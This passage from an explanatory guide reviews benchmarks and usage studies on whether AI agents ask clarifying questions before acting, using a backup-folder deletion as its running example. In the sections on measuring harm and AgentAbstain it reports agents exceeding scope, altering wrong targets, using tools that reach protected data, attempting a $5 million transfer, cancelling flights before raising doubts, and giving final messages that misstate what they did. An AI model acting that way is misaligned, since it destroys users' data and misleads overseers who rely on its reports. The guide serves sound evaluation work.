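- **An option to do nothing** protects the archive, but the disk may fill up if she chooses it every time. The question should say what happens if nothing changes.

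The host application can enforce part of this by adding the option "Leave the files as they are" to every question about deletion and never preselecting a destructive option. Randomizing the order of the options would keep any one of them from always benefiting from being listed first, but it would also cause people who answer from memory to make mistakes.

### Restating the task after an answer

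Even a good answer can fail to change what the agent does. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared how 15 models performed on six kinds of writing and coding tasks when they received full instructions at once and when the details arrived over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several turns. The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less reliable. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover.

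In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause, arguing that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user means. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. The newest models may cope better than those from 2025, but under either explanation, an early guess can keep influencing the work after the user has corrected it.

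This matters whenever an agent asks a question midway through a job. By the time the manager answers, the agent's context contains her vague request, its ninety-day plan, the list of 31 files and perhaps several questions. The agent may add her answer to all this and still delete files from the old list. To avoid this, it should write out the whole task again:

> Free up space in the backup folder by deleting backups more than a year old. Keep accounts-2023.zip, which accounting needs until the March audit. Ask before deleting any other file that has no second copy. Send the report as a table.

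The agent should then make a new list of files from this statement instead of editing the old one. If it has already done a lot of work based on the wrong assumption, the host application can start a new session with the restated task and the facts the agent has checked, but not the abandoned plan.

A restatement can introduce mistakes. If it leaves out the sentence about accounts-2023.zip, an agent in a new session has no reason to keep the file. The host application should therefore attach the manager's instructions and answers in her own words, and show her the restated task before the agent deletes anything permanently.

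## Testing whether an agent asks well

If an agent clears a backup folder without asking and nobody complains, it may have judged well or been lucky. A developer can only find out by testing the agent on tasks where someone already knows what the instructions leave out.

### Building the test

A developer can make such tasks out of ordinary ones:

1. Collect tasks with complete instructions that the agent can already do, so that a later failure doesn't simply reflect a lack of skill.
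2. Remove a piece of information from each.
3. Run the agent several times on the shortened version to check that the removal matters.
4. Give the agent a way to ask, and a simulated user to answer.
5. Run matching tasks in which nothing important is missing, to see whether the agent asks anyway.

*LHAW*, from February 2026, describes software that does most of this automatically. The researchers sort the information in an instruction into the same four kinds as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*:

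| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when the job is finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | The limits and rules for doing it | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

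A language model split each instruction into pieces and gave every piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how much the task needs it and one for how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces to remove were those with the highest value of need × (1 − guessability). These scores are predictions, so the researchers ran agents on each shortened task to test them. They called a missing piece outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded with the same result.

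Sometimes every run counted as a failure only because the shortened instruction was a complete new task. If someone deletes the age limits from a request for all users between 18 and 34, an agent that returns all users has followed the instruction. The researchers used a language model to find these cases and discarded them. That left 285 variants: 100 tool-using tasks, 100 code repairs and 85 office tasks. Of these, 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The benign variants serve as controls, because an agent that asks about them interrupts someone over a detail it could have worked out.

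All 285 variants have pieces deleted. In a side experiment, the researchers instead replaced pieces with vague words such as "the file". This could be harder for agents, which often made a confident wrong assumption where a missing piece might have prompted a question. The manager's "old backups" is similarly vague, so the published tasks may understate how often an agent would guess at a request like hers.

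Some gaps also appear only once work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people build three to five gaps, which they call blockers, into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent can't know that accounts-2023.zip has no second copy until it searches for one, so a test with all its gaps in the opening instruction would leave out the most important question about the backups.

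Trinh and colleagues also made sure that agents needed to ask and that the answers were enough to solve the task. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers. But every task contains several blockers, so the results can't show how often an agent interrupts someone when nothing is missing.

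*AgentAbstain* covers that with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead in the second. For the backups, both tasks could use the same folder and instruction, with a second copy of accounts-2023.zip stored safely elsewhere only in the first task. The agent passes only if it deletes the file in the first task and stops in the second. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of the pairs.

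### Scoring the questions

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of which need a question. The agent asks in 50 tasks, and in 30 of those a question was needed. Precision is the share of its questions that were justified, 30/50 = 60%. Recall is the share of the necessary questions that it asked, 30/40 = 75%. F1, which Matsnev also used, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 67%

An agent that asked in all 100 tasks would have a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%. The first agent's judgement about when to ask therefore raises F1 by only ten percentage points over always asking.

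When a task has several gaps, it is better to count individual questions and blockers, as Trinh and colleagues do. An agent can't get a good score under this method by asking about everything. If it uncovers four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its F1 is 14.5%.

F1 gives every missed question the same weight, so it is a poor safety measure. Suppose that in 4 of the 40 tasks a wrong guess destroys an archive, a loss of 1,000, and in the other 36 someone has to redo a report, a loss of 20. Each question adds a loss of 5, and an agent guesses wrong whenever it fails to ask a necessary question. Agent A is the one above, and the ten questions it missed were all about reports. Agent B asks every necessary question about reports and no needless ones, but misses all four about archives.

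| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 67% | 95% |
| Loss from asking | 50 × 5 = 250 | 36 × 5 = 180 |
| Loss from missed questions | 10 × 20 = 200 | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |
| Total loss | **450** | **4,180** |

Agent B has a much higher F1 but does nine times as much damage. Developers should at least report recall separately for questions that guard against permanent harm. None of the benchmarks described here weights missed questions by the harm that results, though three directly measure harmful or unauthorised actions.

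### How much asking helps an agent finish

In *LHAW*'s tool-using tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version at least once in three tries. With one detail removed, it solved 60.5%, and letting it ask questions raised that by 13.2 points. With two details removed, it solved 38.7%, and letting it ask raised that by 41.9 points.

The percentages imply that 38 tasks had one detail removed, so 13.2 points is five tasks. The 100% also results from how the researchers chose the tasks, since they kept only those that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three tries. Opus would probably have failed a few of the complete tasks in a new set of tries, so the missing detail may not explain the whole fall.

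The next table shows how often each model asked, and how many points of success it gained from being able to ask.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | asked in 73% of runs, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
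| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

How often a model asks questions can vary widely with the kind of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its office runs and 11% of its code repairs, so a developer can't assume an agent that asks well about code will also ask well about files.

The researchers also divided each gain by the number of questions. On the tool-using tasks, Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points from nearly 500 questions, or 0.07 per question. This ratio is reasonable for comparing how much two agents question people for the same benefit, but it overstates how well an agent does if it seldom asks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio overall, 0.24, on office work, where it asked in fewer than one run in five and gained less than five points.

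Adding a sentence about the user's time to the prompt changed how many questions Sonnet 4.5 asked. Without one, it asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 23.3 points in average score, which included credit for partly finished work. When the prompt described a user sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent "a factual failure", it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The questions it dropped were mostly the right ones to drop, since it asked least about benign gaps. But destroying accounting's archive isn't obviously a factual failure, so a developer who copied that wording could suppress the question that matters. Developers need to test the agent with the exact prompt it will use in deployment.

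Many of the questions were also badly written. A language model reviewed the runs in which the agent asked questions and found problems with question quality in 97% of those runs for GPT-5.2 and 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common problem was combining several questions into one.

The results from Trinh and colleagues look much worse. Success again means solving a task at least once in three tries.

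| Model | Databases: success with full information → when it must ask | Recall, precision | Programming: success with full information → when it must ask | Recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61%, 54% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 35%, 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59%, 36% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36%, 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 23%, 54% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27%, 52% |
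| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14%, 55% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 24%, 57% |

Part of the collapse comes from the scoring, because an agent passes only if it resolves every blocker in a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it will ask about all four in only 14% of runs. Given three runs, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once, which is close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved. Opus 4.6's recall of 61% is mediocre, but the success rate makes its questioning look worse than it is.

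The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief and showed no sign of doubt. Opus 4.6 often had doubts. In 45% of its failures that the researchers attributed to alignment, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A developer can probably do more about the second fault, for example by having the host application hold any submission that the agent has described as a guess. Training may help with both. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a blocker and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. Its precision and recall improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. They tested this on only 30 tasks of each type.

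### Measuring harm instead of failure

A benchmark that scores only task completion can reward a dangerous agent. Ji and colleagues avoided this by checking what had changed in the system. For each of their 69 jobs, they listed the objects the agent should alter and the ones it had to leave alone. Ordinary software then compared the files, commands and service records before and after the run. It recorded a "wrong target" if the agent had altered something else, and "excess scope" if the agent had done more than the job required, such as by using too broad a command.

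| Agent and model | Did the right thing and nothing more | Wrong target or excess scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 completed the most jobs correctly but also did the most damage, because it rarely stopped. Ranking these agents by completed jobs would put the most damaging one first.

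The table counts all runs. Among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% had a violation. The abstract gives this higher range without saying that it leaves out runs where the agent stopped. Developers need the higher figures to judge how much to trust an agent that has gone ahead, and the table's lower figures to see how often a request ends in damage.

The danger of an action had little effect on whether agents asked or acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained development system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Among the runs in which they acted, agents chose the wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the object exactly and 75.1% of the time when it was vaguest.

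Even when the instruction named its target exactly, agents exceeded their scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Asking which file the manager means won't stop an agent from deleting that file with a command that also deletes others. The problem was worst where many things share one setting. Across all runs, agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% of jobs on issue trackers and similar tools, and in 77.2% of jobs on infrastructure and monitoring. For those jobs, a narrower set of permitted commands would probably help more than better questions.

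An agent's own account of what it did is also unreliable, so *AgentAbstain* compares its actions with its final message. Over all 17 models, the runs in which the agent should have stopped ended like this:

| What the agent did | What its final message said | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | It was refusing or needed an answer | 59.9% |
| Held back | Nothing to that effect | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Nothing to that effect | 19.7% |
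| Went ahead | It was refusing or needed an answer | 2.6% |

Only the first row counts as a pass. About half the tasks were requests for information rather than action. Going ahead with those meant delivering an unjustified report, so not every failure involved damage.

The last row is the smallest and the most dangerous. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the agent could change something, GPT-5.1 acted before raising the problem in 10.1% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. Someone who read only the final messages would think these agents were careful. In the backups example, the agent might delete accounts-2023.zip and a minute later write "I've stopped, because accounts-2023.zip has no other copy", so the test has to inspect the folder.

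In other runs, three models recklessly tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, with Claude Opus 4.7 close behind at 59.4%. On average, the models responded correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. They declined or asked about as often when an action would change something (63.0% of runs) as when the task only involved information (62.0%). Conflicting evidence was the hardest case, with 28% of pairs correct, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed.

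When the reason to stop came up during the work, agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output 74% of the time. So a note in the backup folder saying "last copy" may not be enough to make an agent ask. These tasks treat a refusal and a question as equally good, but a refusal doesn't help the manager free any space, so a developer who reuses the design should score the two separately. Each model had only one try at each task. A language model wrote the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each person judged at least 94% of them well designed.

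*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, tests the newest models of any of these benchmarks, including two versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four host applications three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs, and gave separate scores for finishing the task and for respecting the constraints.

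| What the agent lacked | Finished | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the most worrying result in these studies. When nobody stated the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished the task and met the constraints. Counting only finished tasks would have missed this failure.

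The agents had never seen the rules, so they weren't disobeying anyone, but accounting loses its archive whether an agent ignores a rule or never hears of it. The researchers had deliberately included tools that could reach protected information or go beyond what the task allowed, and agents used them. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4%, since few agents asked. That is another reason to rely on blocks and restricted accounts for constraints that users may forget to mention.

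The low scores on tasks with missing goals overstate how badly the agents did. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted was counted as not having finished.

How often agents asked depended more on the host application than on the model. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs where something was unclear or missing, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three applications. Performance with full instructions was also a poor predictor of performance without them. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second of the five models when they had full instructions, but fourth and fifth when they didn't.

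In the repeated runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 39.9% of the unclear tasks, but all three times on only 11.0%. Scoring usually counts one success in three as a pass. That is fair for measuring skill but not safety, because an agent that deletes the archive in two runs and asks about it in the third would pass. For harmful actions, a developer should count a task as failed if any run does harm.

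### Questions in real use

Evidence from real users avoids the artificial set-up but has a gap of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the reasons why it stopped were:

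| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The agent asks more when the work is harder, which is encouraging. But Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the figures. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations by hand. More fundamentally, recall can't be calculated from usage data, because nobody knows how many questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

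Interruptions can be an indirect sign that an agent missed a question it should have asked. When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the time they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions must be cases where a question would have helped. Developers can collect such cases from their own logs and turn them into tests.

Random samples of logs will include too few of the rare, serious cases. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that 0.8% were irreversible. Someone who reviewed 1,000 actions at random would see about eight irreversible ones, and probably none involving an archive. Reviewers would do better to pull out every irreversible action and check whether the agent should have asked first.

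### Making the test more like an office

The simulated users in *LHAW* and in the tests by Trinh and colleagues are as patient and well informed as the one in the CLARITI study. Scores from such tests probably overstate how much a question helps, but they may still fairly indicate whether the agent asks at all.

A developer can give the simulated user human faults. It could say "I don't know" one time in five, give a wrong answer now and then, take three days to reply, or agree with whatever the question suggests. The score should depend on which files are left in the folder at the end. A smaller trial with real staff and files nobody needs can show whether the simulated faults are realistic.

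The missing details also differ from natural omissions. A researcher can only remove details that somebody once thought worth including in the instructions, but the manager left out accounting's archive because she had never thought about it. The best source for omissions like hers is a record of past accidents and near misses, including those at other companies.

A hundred trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes the last copy of a file less than once in 1,000 times, a developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a single such deletion. That is feasible with a small folder of test files, and software can check the result. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the host application changes. Most of the models in these studies already have successors that nobody has put through the same tests.
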